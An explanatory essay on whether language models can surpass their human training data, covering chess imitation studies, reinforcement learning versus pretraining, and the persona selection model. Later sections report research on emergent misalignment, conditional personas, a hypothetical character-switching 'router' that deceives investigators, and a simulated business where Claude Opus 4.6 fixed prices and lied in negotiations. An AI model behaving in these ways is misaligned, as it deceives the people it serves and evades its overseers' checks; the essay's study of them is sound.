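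This works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If the players chose the best move 40% of the time but made the same mistake 50% of the time, lowering the temperature far enough would lead the model to make that mistake every time and play worse than they did.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with real games. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess site, using the usual next-token loss. The training data contained only the written moves and the result of each game, with no board or rules. In play, a model lost if it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500. They then rated each model from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three reduced strengths.

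At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of about 1,500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1,450 scores about 93% against one rated 1,000, so the first model was much stronger than any player whose games it was trained on. The models exceeded their rating caps only at low temperatures, as the theorem implies.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. In the first model's games, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

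The third model did not surpass its cap of 1,500. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data wasn't varied enough. In common positions, moves varied most among players rated up to 1,000, less among those up to 1,300, and least among those up to 1,500. A player rated 1,000 may play like one rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but carelessness doesn't explain the gap between 1,500 and 2,000. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers could measure variety only in common positions, which mostly occur near the start or end of a game. A small network playing without a board might also have trouble getting far beyond 1,500, whoever it learned from. That would help explain why the first two models ended up so close.

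These models were still slightly weaker than Stockfish's lowest tested level. In the replies to Yudkowsky's essay, the commenter titotal predicted that even a much larger model, a GPT trained on every human chess game, would learn to play human chess and be crushed by Stockfish. The chess experiment doesn't contradict this. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts couldn't.

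### Combining what different people know

Voting fails when most people share a misconception. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways a model can outperform its sources. The researchers tested all three by fine-tuning language models on paragraphs about an invented world. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs about its people and places, wrote the paragraphs.

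The first test reproduced the voting effect with experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts and made independent errors. A GPT-2 model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1.

People also tend to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test split equally between the two fields, each scores 60%. If 80% of the text on each subject comes from the person who knows it, a model that matches the text scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, which beats both people even at a temperature of 1. The earlier theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that every writer is equally likely to have written about every subject. Abreu and colleagues found that a model could reach almost perfect accuracy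 when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, if there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew.

In the remaining case, no expert knows the answer. One expert might know where a person was born and another which language is spoken there, but naming the language of the person's birthplace requires both facts. A one-billion-parameter Llama model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on word associations. Varying the wording of the individual facts raised this to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate fact before answering, it got more than 60%. This suggests that a model can produce knowledge none of the experts had, although much less easily than it corrects their mistakes. The experiment doesn't cover what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, in which a model would find a method that isn't a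 combination of its sources' knowledge.

Diversity also matters when models vote together. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three copies of the same language model discussed a question and did no better than pooling that model's separate answers. Mixed groups were more accurate than the models from Anthropic or OpenAI alone, but less accurate than Google's model alone. A group's vote can be less accurate than its best member when that member is clearly better and the others share the same biases.

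In other kinds of imitation learning, researchers deal with this by estimating how skilled each demonstrator is. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) used this approach with six demonstrators who chose well only 5% to 15% of the time, and its method significantly outperformed every other method that wasn't given the demonstrators' true skill. A language model gets no skill estimates in pretraining, but it can often infer what kind of author wrote a text, so a user can write a prompt that implies a very competent author.

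### Asking for a better result than usual

Sutskever's answer to the ceiling argument depends on prompts of this kind. He told Patel that if the model is good enough, a user could ask it what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but the model might extrapolate from people who do. When Patel asked where the extra insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from data about ordinary people. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

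Tom Shlomi, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, gives a more concrete version. Texts often state an outcome before the events that led to it. If chess records name the winner before the moves, a user could write that White wins and let the model supply White's moves. Shlomi argues that a good enough predictor would then play at a superhuman level. Stating that White wins may make strong moves by White more likely, but it also makes blunders by Black more likely, so a model could match the stated result by generating bad moves for Black. It couldn't do this against a real opponent, who would choose Black's moves.

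Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built a system that works on the same principle. They took recordings of software playing games or controlling simulated robots, and added up the reward that followed each point in a recording. They then trained a GPT-style network on sequences in this order:

reward still to come, situation, action, reward still to come, situation, action, …

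The network learned to predict the actions. The total is calculated in hindsight, so it gives the network information about how well the rest of the episode went. After training, the researchers gave the network a high target and let it choose actions, lowering the target whenever it earned some reward.

One test used a game with three rooms, in which a player succeeds by picking up a key in the first room and then reaching a door in the last. The training data came from players who moved at random and succeeded 3.1% of the time. If a fifth of those players picked up the key, a prompt calling for success would raise the probability of picking it up from 20% to 100%, because every successful player must have picked it up. After training on 10,000 random episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a network trained to copy the same players without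 seeing the outcomes.

The data here did contain some good play, though very little, and copying only the successful episodes worked just as well, at 95.1%. Copying only the best episodes did worse when data was scarce. On the video game Breakout, where a professional player's score is set to 100, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, while a network that copied only the best 10% of the data scored 28.5. The Decision Transformer could also learn about the game from bad episodes without imitating them.

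There is also some evidence of extrapolation. When Chen and colleagues set targets for the game Seaquest above the best result in the training data, the system sometimes beat that result. But the data was poor, and in the main comparison the system scored only 2.5 on the same scale, so it had plenty of room to improve.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls trajectory stitching the Decision Transformer's central limitation. One episode may start well and end badly, while another starts badly and ends well. An ideal learner would join the two good halves, but a network that predicts actions from the final result may never have seen a good result follow from the good start. The textbook also describes later versions designed to fix this.

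Asking a model for good outcomes can also select for luck. Suppose the data includes people who bought lottery tickets, and the largest gains went to the few who won. A model asked for a very large gain would buy a ticket, because people with such gains had done so, but the request wouldn't improve its chance of winning.

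## Do superhuman results come from pretraining or from reinforcement learning?

Language models have now proved theorems that no person had proved, so the imitation ceiling doesn't hold for the finished systems. It could still hold for pretraining, because developers also train these systems with reinforcement learning. They often use verifiable rewards, meaning a program checks whether each answer is right. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. Developers have since shifted towards large amounts of reinforcement learning.

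### The case that imitation runs out

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, credits pretraining with most of what current models can do, and expects this to limit them. When a model writes one step of a skilful plan, Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, says that 99% of the explanation is that people would write the same thing in similar circumstances. He illustrates this with partly invented chances of producing a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ for an untrained network, 0.1% after pretraining, and 30% after all the reinforcement learning. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining contributes

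log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 bits

and everything afterwards contributes about 8. Byrnes therefore sees post-training as favouring some of the behaviours a model already has over others.

Dividing the credit this way almost guarantees that pretraining gets most of it, because an untrained network can't write English or algebra, and most of the 156 bits go towards learning to. A commenter on Byrnes's *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) adds that some bits matter far more than others. Knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for takes up space in a model but has little to do with how well it reasons.

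The same essay also compares how much a model can learn from each kind of training. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, a rollout thousands of tokens long may get only a pass or a fail, which carries at most one bit of information, and only 0.14 bits on average if the model passes 2% of the time. Byrnes estimates that reinforcement learning could use half of the training computation and supply 0.01% of the information. When readers asked why companies would then spend so much on it, Byrnes replied that companies care a great deal about the small change it makes, and that the only known cheaper way to get that change is to copy a model that already has it.

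Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) turns this into an either/or. It recognises only two workable ways for an AI to find actions that achieve something impressive. The AI can do what skilled people do, or it can select actions by their results, as reinforcement learning and planning do. Either language models will continue to depend mainly on imitation, in which case they will never get far beyond human data and a different kind of AI will overtake them, or someone will push them beyond it by making them depend on results. (Byrnes's main concern is what that would do to their motives.)

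A thought experiment supports the first half of this claim. In it, millions of language models spend thousands of years sealed in a box with a virtual world to explore. People in a similar position invented writing, science and industry without any outside training data, but Byrnes thinks the models wouldn't. He doubts that a model could use centuries of new, interlocking ideas if they existed only in its context, so the ideas would have to go into its weights. If the models kept whatever ideas seemed right, their errors would compound, so the choice of what to keep would have to depend on what worked. Over the centuries, what the models learned from results would replace what they had learned from people.

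David Silver and Richard Sutton similarly argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that systems must learn from their own experience to get far beyond human knowledge. Silver was first author of a 2017 paper on a Go program that learned without human games, and Sutton co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Board games are the best evidence for their view. Byrnes points out that AlphaZero overtook centuries of chess and Go knowledge in training runs of 72 hours. But few other subjects have the exact rules and clear winners that let a program play millions of games against itself and get a definite result each time.

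### Would a good imitator also imitate discovery?

Victor Levoso objects that people invent things, so a perfect imitator of people would too, and could go as far beyond its training data as people have gone beyond theirs. If the models in the box got stuck, that would show that they were bad imitators, not that imitation has a limit.

Byrnes answers that a model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not the learning process that changed him. If a thousand people kept diaries while studying the subject, Byrnes would expect a model trained on the diaries to learn category theory and the usual misconceptions about it, but not how to make sense of a field that nobody has invented yet.

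In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes proposes an experiment that he says nobody has run. Researchers would train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and ask it questions that go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail, because understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and the network has only a fixed number of layers per token in which to build one concept on another.

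A commenter replies that the model could write down what it had worked out and continue from there, so the number of layers wouldn't limit the length of its reasoning. Byrnes says that such notes are just more text, and that the prompt was already full of explanations. Others suggest regularly fine-tuning the model on its own notes. Byrnes leaves open whether that could work, but says the learning would then come from the program that updates the weights, not from imitation. This much narrower argument allows that a system built on a language model might make one discovery after another, and denies only that copying human text would enable it to.

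### Counting attempts

Whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities is easier to test. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that models trained with verifiable rewards spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into smaller calculations. Perhaps the base model could already do this but rarely did.

Researchers check by giving both models many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

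pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%, chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model has this 2% chance on each of 100 problems, and reinforcement learning produces a model that always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% of the problems and the base model solves 2% on average. With 256 attempts, the trained model still solves 60%, but the base model solves 99.4% on average.

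*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of reversal on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The mathematics tests used Qwen and Llama base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

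With so many attempts, a model can get some answers by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the problems that models rarely got right. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in school arithmetic and for 5 of 6 in the AIME. Programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern, so luck isn't the main explanation.

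One model in the study did outperform its base model at every number of attempts. Its developers had trained it on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This method, called distillation, is a form of imitation. In these experiments, imitating a better reasoner expanded the range of problems a model could solve, while reinforcement learning mostly made it more reliable.

Pass@k can overstate a model's ability because it counts problems the model almost never solves. Byrnes considers a problem that requires 20 correct steps in a row. A model with a 10% chance at each step succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises the chance to 95%, it succeeds 36% of the time. Byrnes wouldn't call that a new way of solving the problem, since the model could already take every step, but in practice the ability is new.

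### Getting more from the base model

If a base model already has these abilities, a better sampling method might bring them out without further training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens the probabilities one token at a time, which can give a different result.

Suppose a base model gives 40% of its probability to a solution that starts with method A, and 30% to each of two solutions that start with method B (the numbers are invented). At a temperature of 0.25, the program compares the two openings, which have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and chooses A only 16% of the time. Karan and Du's method, power sampling, instead raises the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power. The solution with method A then gets

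0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴) = 61%

A program can't list every possible answer, so it approximates this by trial and error. It repeatedly picks a place in the answer, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version largely by comparing the probabilities the base model gives to the old and new versions. On mathematics problems, the method generated almost nine times as many tokens as writing one answer.

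For the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | Competition mathematics | Python exercises | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Low temperature alone gave two-thirds of the improvement that reinforcement learning gave in mathematics. Some of power sampling's larger leads are less impressive because the model it was compared with scored poorly. Reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered the programming score of a smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, from 21.3% to 13.4%, which accounts for part of power sampling's 60-point lead.

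Power sampling failed on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with a version they had trained with reinforcement learning. Training raised the success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. On two years of these problems, power sampling did no better overall than always taking the base model's most likely token, and it produced more answers that got stuck in repetition or never reached a conclusion.

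They then let the base model write, but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected only about 4% of positions, but they raised the success rate to 18.4%, achieving about nine-tenths of the gain from training. With the substitutions, every response began with "Alright". Making the base model start with that word alone brought its success rate to 13.2%.

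Venhoff and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar view using a different method in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They sorted the sentences in models' reasoning into types, such as announcing the next step or recalling a relevant fact, and concluded that reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to use skills that the base model already has.

Learning when to steer the base model seems difficult, however. Zhang and colleagues tried fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait", which often precede a check, and couldn't reproduce the benefit. Using the base model's own first choice at the 4% of positions gave only 14.7%. The base model can evidently carry out most of a solution once something steers it at the right moments, but a trained model did the steering in this experiment, so the success may depend on that model's skill.

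### What one round of reward can do

A formula makes the idea of bringing out existing behaviour more precise. Developers sometimes reward a model for good answers while penalising it for moving away from the base model. They then maximise

average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ base model)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is

new probability ∝ old probability · exp(reward / β)

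To see why, call this reweighted distribution p*. The quantity being maximised equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the new model and p*, so it is highest when the two are the same.

Suppose the base model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1. The rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.25. The right answer's weight becomes 0.1 × e⁴, or 5.46, while the wrong answer's stays at 0.9:

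5.46 / (5.46 + 0.9) = 86%

The model now usually gives the answer that used to be rarer, although it has learned no new answers. Power sampling fits the same formula, with the logarithm of the model's own probability as the reward. It therefore helps when a model's more probable answers tend to be right, which may be why it did well on easier problems and badly on the AIME.

With these settings, one round can multiply the odds of the right answer by at most e⁴, or about 55. An answer that starts at one in a million stays below one in 10,000. If the developers then use the new model as the base and repeat the process, the odds can rise another 55-fold. The answer's probability can reach 14% after three rounds and 90% after four.

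In theory, four rounds are the same as one round with a quarter of the penalty. In practice, four rounds can do more, because a model learns only from the answers it writes, and each round changes which answers it tends to write. If a hard problem needs two tricks and the model uses each 1% of the time, it will use both about once in 10,000 attempts, so a few attempts will almost certainly teach it nothing. If training on easier problems first raises each rate to 90%, the model will use both tricks 81% of the time, and rewards on the hard problem can then improve how it combines them. The formula also treats every problem separately, while a network uses the same weights for all of them and can carry a skill from one to another.

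Yue and colleagues didn't use the penalty in most of their runs, so it isn't what limited their models. When they added a very weak one, pass@1 was similar but pass@128 was much lower. Lack of exploration is a more likely cause. They suggest longer training and repeated interaction with an environment as ways to generate new experience.

### Problems that no attempt solves

In the most common algorithm, GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

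advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of eight attempts is right, that attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong attempt gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, all eight will be wrong 99.2% of the time.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get past this. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the problems at the edge of its ability. They trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these, then used ordinary reinforcement learning on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They did this three times, finding a new set of problems at the edge of the model's ability at the start of each round.

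Training that included a teacher's solutions raised pass@256 on mathematics tests by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This is good evidence that training can extend the set of problems a model can solve, but not that reinforcement learning alone can do so, because the teacher supplied solutions that the models hadn't found. Several of the five models had also already been through post-training, so the starting point wasn't always a base model.

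*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, reports that long enough reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks produced solutions that the base model never found in any number of attempts. Byrnes, who says he only skimmed the paper, isn't convinced. Its graphs stop at 256 attempts. The tasks also seem to need long answers, so a modest improvement at every step could turn almost certain failure into regular success. That would explain the result even if the model had learned no new methods, but Byrnes considers the question open.

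These experiments all used models that are small by current standards. Byrnes warns against relying too much on the studies that favour his view, because they are old and don't use the best models or training methods.

### The mathematics of 2026

The problems in those studies had known answers, but in 2026 models also solved many open problems. OpenAI's Astra solved ten major ones. Zvi notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that other models could solve them too once someone pointed them at the problems, even without hints. Some of the ability therefore already existed but hadn't been used.

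In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

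In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* says the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

These results show that a system that starts from human text can produce things the people who wrote the text didn't know, and can surpass the best of them. They don't show that pretraining alone could have achieved this, since reinforcement learning, the number of agents and the checking of proofs may all have contributed.

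Checking makes a particularly large difference. Pass@k counts a success even if nobody can tell which attempt was right, but a proof checker can pick it out. If an agent had only a one in 10,000 chance of finding a certain proof, 10,000 independent attempts would find it 63% of the time. (The agents on a real project may build on one another's work, so this is only an illustration.)

Outsiders know little about how developers divide computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Byrnes puts reinforcement learning's share at 20%, based on one source, but says it could be over half. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three OpenAI researchers discuss an earlier model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They say they used general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard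 to verify, and not formal proof tools. This doesn't tell us how much pretraining contributed to the model's performance.

Byrnes told Liron, the host of the podcast Doom Debates, that models succeed at the Olympiad because they were trained on tens of thousands of such problems, which call for a limited number of techniques. Success on open problems is harder to explain this way, although some of them may also be solvable by combining known techniques in new ways.

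Byrnes's 2026 essay predates the Navier–Stokes proof, but in the discussion below it he had already responded to earlier results. He said that mathematicians could quickly understand the models' proofs using concepts they already had. To him, learning such a proof was more like hearing a stranger's name than like spending years on a new subject. He contrasted this with AlphaZero, which built a whole body of knowledge for itself.

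That is a real difference, but it makes the ceiling much higher. A system could prove many theorems that no human expert had been able to prove and still be below that ceiling. Liron makes a similar point about people who say AI can't be creative because it hasn't invented general relativity, since almost no human could have done that either.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning are also becoming harder to separate. A commenter on Byrnes's essay describes a common method in which models produce many attempts, a program keeps the successful ones, and developers train the next model to imitate them. The last step uses the next-token loss, but reinforcement learning and checking helped create the text. If one company trained a model to imitate another's reasoning transcripts, Byrnes would credit the gains to reinforcement learning.

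Another commenter asks whether anyone has given a leading 2026 base model 1,000 attempts at recent competition problems. A developer with both the base and reinforcement-trained versions of a model could run that test. But to measure what human text alone contributed, the developer would need a base model trained on no text from models that had been through reinforcement learning.

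## Does the simulator picture survive reward-based training?

janus's case for calling a language model a simulator relied on the fact that pretraining never samples the model's outputs and scores what they lead to. Reinforcement learning does both, so a chatbot or coding agent might be a different kind of system from the base model it started as. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog, argue that the two are still much alike. In their account, pretraining teaches a network to write as a great many characters, or personas. Post-training selects one of them, which they call the Assistant, and refines it. Someone who talks to Claude is mostly dealing with that character.

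Marks and colleagues credit the basic idea to janus, Andreas, Shanahan and others. They use it to predict that training the Assistant to give a certain response to a certain request should also make it more like the sort of character who would respond that way in other respects.

Some results fit this prediction. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. Another team trained a model on statements that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

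### Insecure code

The best-known result of this kind is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security hole. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the holes. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Training on secure answers to the same requests had no such effect, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

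Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced the effect in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it each of eight open-ended questions 30 times. Another model graded the answers and rated 17% to 35% of them misaligned. After training on good advice in the same fields, it rated at most 0.5% misaligned.

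On the persona account, the training examples are evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the network starts by giving a probability of 99% to a well-meaning Assistant and 1% to a malicious one. A well-meaning programmer slips a security hole into 1% of answers, and a malicious one into 50%. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 50:

- after one example: 1/99 × 50 = 0.51, a probability of 34%
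- after two examples: 1/99 × 50² = 25, a probability of 96%

The malicious character is now much more likely, and it has malicious views on many subjects besides code. If the users had asked for insecure code, both characters would have supplied it, so the ratio would be 1 and the probability of malice would stay at 1%.

Fine-tuning doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, and Marks and colleagues think that describing it purely as updating on evidence goes too far. But the example shows why a narrow fault might spread and why its context matters.

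### When the user asks for the bad code

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. These models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a technique. A developer adds a short instruction calling for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. With "You are a malicious, evil assistant" added to the insecure-code examples, GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. Training on a dataset of harmless but eccentric tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also produced some misalignment, and the same instruction reduced it.

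Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. This follows from the next-token loss, whose push on a token is proportional to 1 minus the model's probability for it. If the model gives a bad answer's next token a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 90%, the push is only 0.1.

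This explanation doesn't require the model to learn a character, because inoculation also works on a habit like speaking Spanish. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the prompt during training, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. Inoculation is therefore good evidence that models learn less from behaviour that the context already explains, but weaker evidence that what they learn is a character.

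Inoculation can also hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 after training on the classroom version of the insecure code. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when they wrapped each question in a note about preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. (GPT-4o showed the effect only faintly, at 0.3%.)

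Mixing in good data had a similar result. When 90% of the examples were insecure code and 10% were ordinary helpful chat, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the plain questions were misaligned. With a system prompt to format each answer as a Python string, 25% were misaligned.

By the simple arithmetic above, examples in which the user asks for insecure code should leave the Assistant unchanged in every context. These models had instead learned to produce different characters, which Dubiński and colleagues call conditional personas, in response to small cues. Having to put the answer between Python quotation marks could make the models malicious, but it wouldn't have that effect on an ordinary person or a fictional villain. If the Assistant is a character, something in the network also selects which version of it appears in each context.

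### Traits inside the network

If post-training selects from characters the network already has, researchers should be able to find them in its internal activity. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an auxiliary network on GPT-4o's activity as it read pretraining text, then used it to break the model's activity into 2.1 million features. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and tested the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.

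One of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, controlled misalignment most strongly. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity produced malicious answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other strong features respond to sarcasm, which makes sense, since people often give terrible advice as a joke.

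Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for insecure code or for wrong answers about health, law or car maintenance, and in many cases the resulting models became broadly misaligned. In their written reasoning, some referred to themselves as having a "bad boy" persona or as "AntiGPT". A reward is a single number and contains no example of how a malicious assistant talks, so the details of the character had to come from somewhere else. This is the most direct evidence that reward-based training can work by selecting a character.

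Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their open models. One feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features that had also shifted during fine-tuning had almost no effect. But only a fifth of the features the researchers had picked as promising caused any misalignment, so a suggestive label doesn't reliably show what a feature does.

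They then searched a million web documents for passages that activated the harmful features, and found passages about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning on these passages didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from them did. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the question-and-answer form, or the phrasing of model-written text, must play a part. The persona account can explain why the form would matter, since a dialogue in which the Assistant talks like a tyrant is much stronger evidence about the Assistant's character than a novel about a tyrant. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the form from the effect of the phrasing.

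### Stories about AI after post-training

A network should learn more about the Assistant from documents about AI systems than from documents about tyrants. Tice and colleagues sharply reduced a base model's misaligned choices by adding documents about well-behaved AI to its training data. They then put all four of their base models through the same post-training, using 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses.

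The difference survived. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model pretrained on ordinary web text made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, while the model pretrained with the added documents did so 9% of the time. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout.

After post-training, the model pretrained on extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily target bad behaviour that a model has already learned to represent. Pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment. The post-training included no reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a pretrained character would remain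 in a heavily trained agent.

### Where the agency lies

Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences, and acting to bring about preferred outcomes. AI assistants sometimes behave this way. In a simulated business where its task was to maximise profit, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. Marks and colleagues describe several views of what was pursuing that goal.

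On the "operating system" view, any goals behind the model's behavior belong to the Assistant character. The network runs that character as a computer runs a program, and has no aims of its own. Post-training, on this view, may add something like a content filter, but it doesn't add a new source of goals.

On the "shoggoth" view, named after an alien monster from horror fiction, the network itself has goals and plays the Assistant because doing so serves them. Its goals may be nothing like a person's, and in an unusual enough situation it could stop playing the Assistant. Someone who understood the Assistant perfectly still couldn't predict what the network would do then.

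On the "router" view, which lies between them, post-training gives the network a simple mechanism for choosing characters, and the choice can serve a goal that none of them has. For example, if a company rewards a model for keeping users engaged, the network could learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored, until one holds the user's attention.

Marks and colleagues show how a router could deceive people even if none of the characters it plays is dishonest. Suppose a network can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob for questions about those Olympics. Bob doesn't know about them, so an investigator who searched the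 network for signs of lying might find none.

They give two reasons to expect the character to account for most of the agency. First, post-training may mainly bring out abilities that the base model already has, as some of the experiments in the previous section suggest. Second, a network that can already write as thousands of people pursuing goals can adapt one of them to post-training, which is easier than building a new kind of agent. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands.

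Neither reason is permanent. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman players of chess and Go from random starting weights, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without a human character to build on. Marks and colleagues expect the first reason to weaken as developers spend more on post-training. Their impression, which is not based on a measurement, is that the persona model did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

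The text that post-trained models write outside a chat is some evidence against the shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file, much as a base model might. An agent with its own goals could have used the opportunity to pursue them, although a cautious one might not have.

### The coin toss

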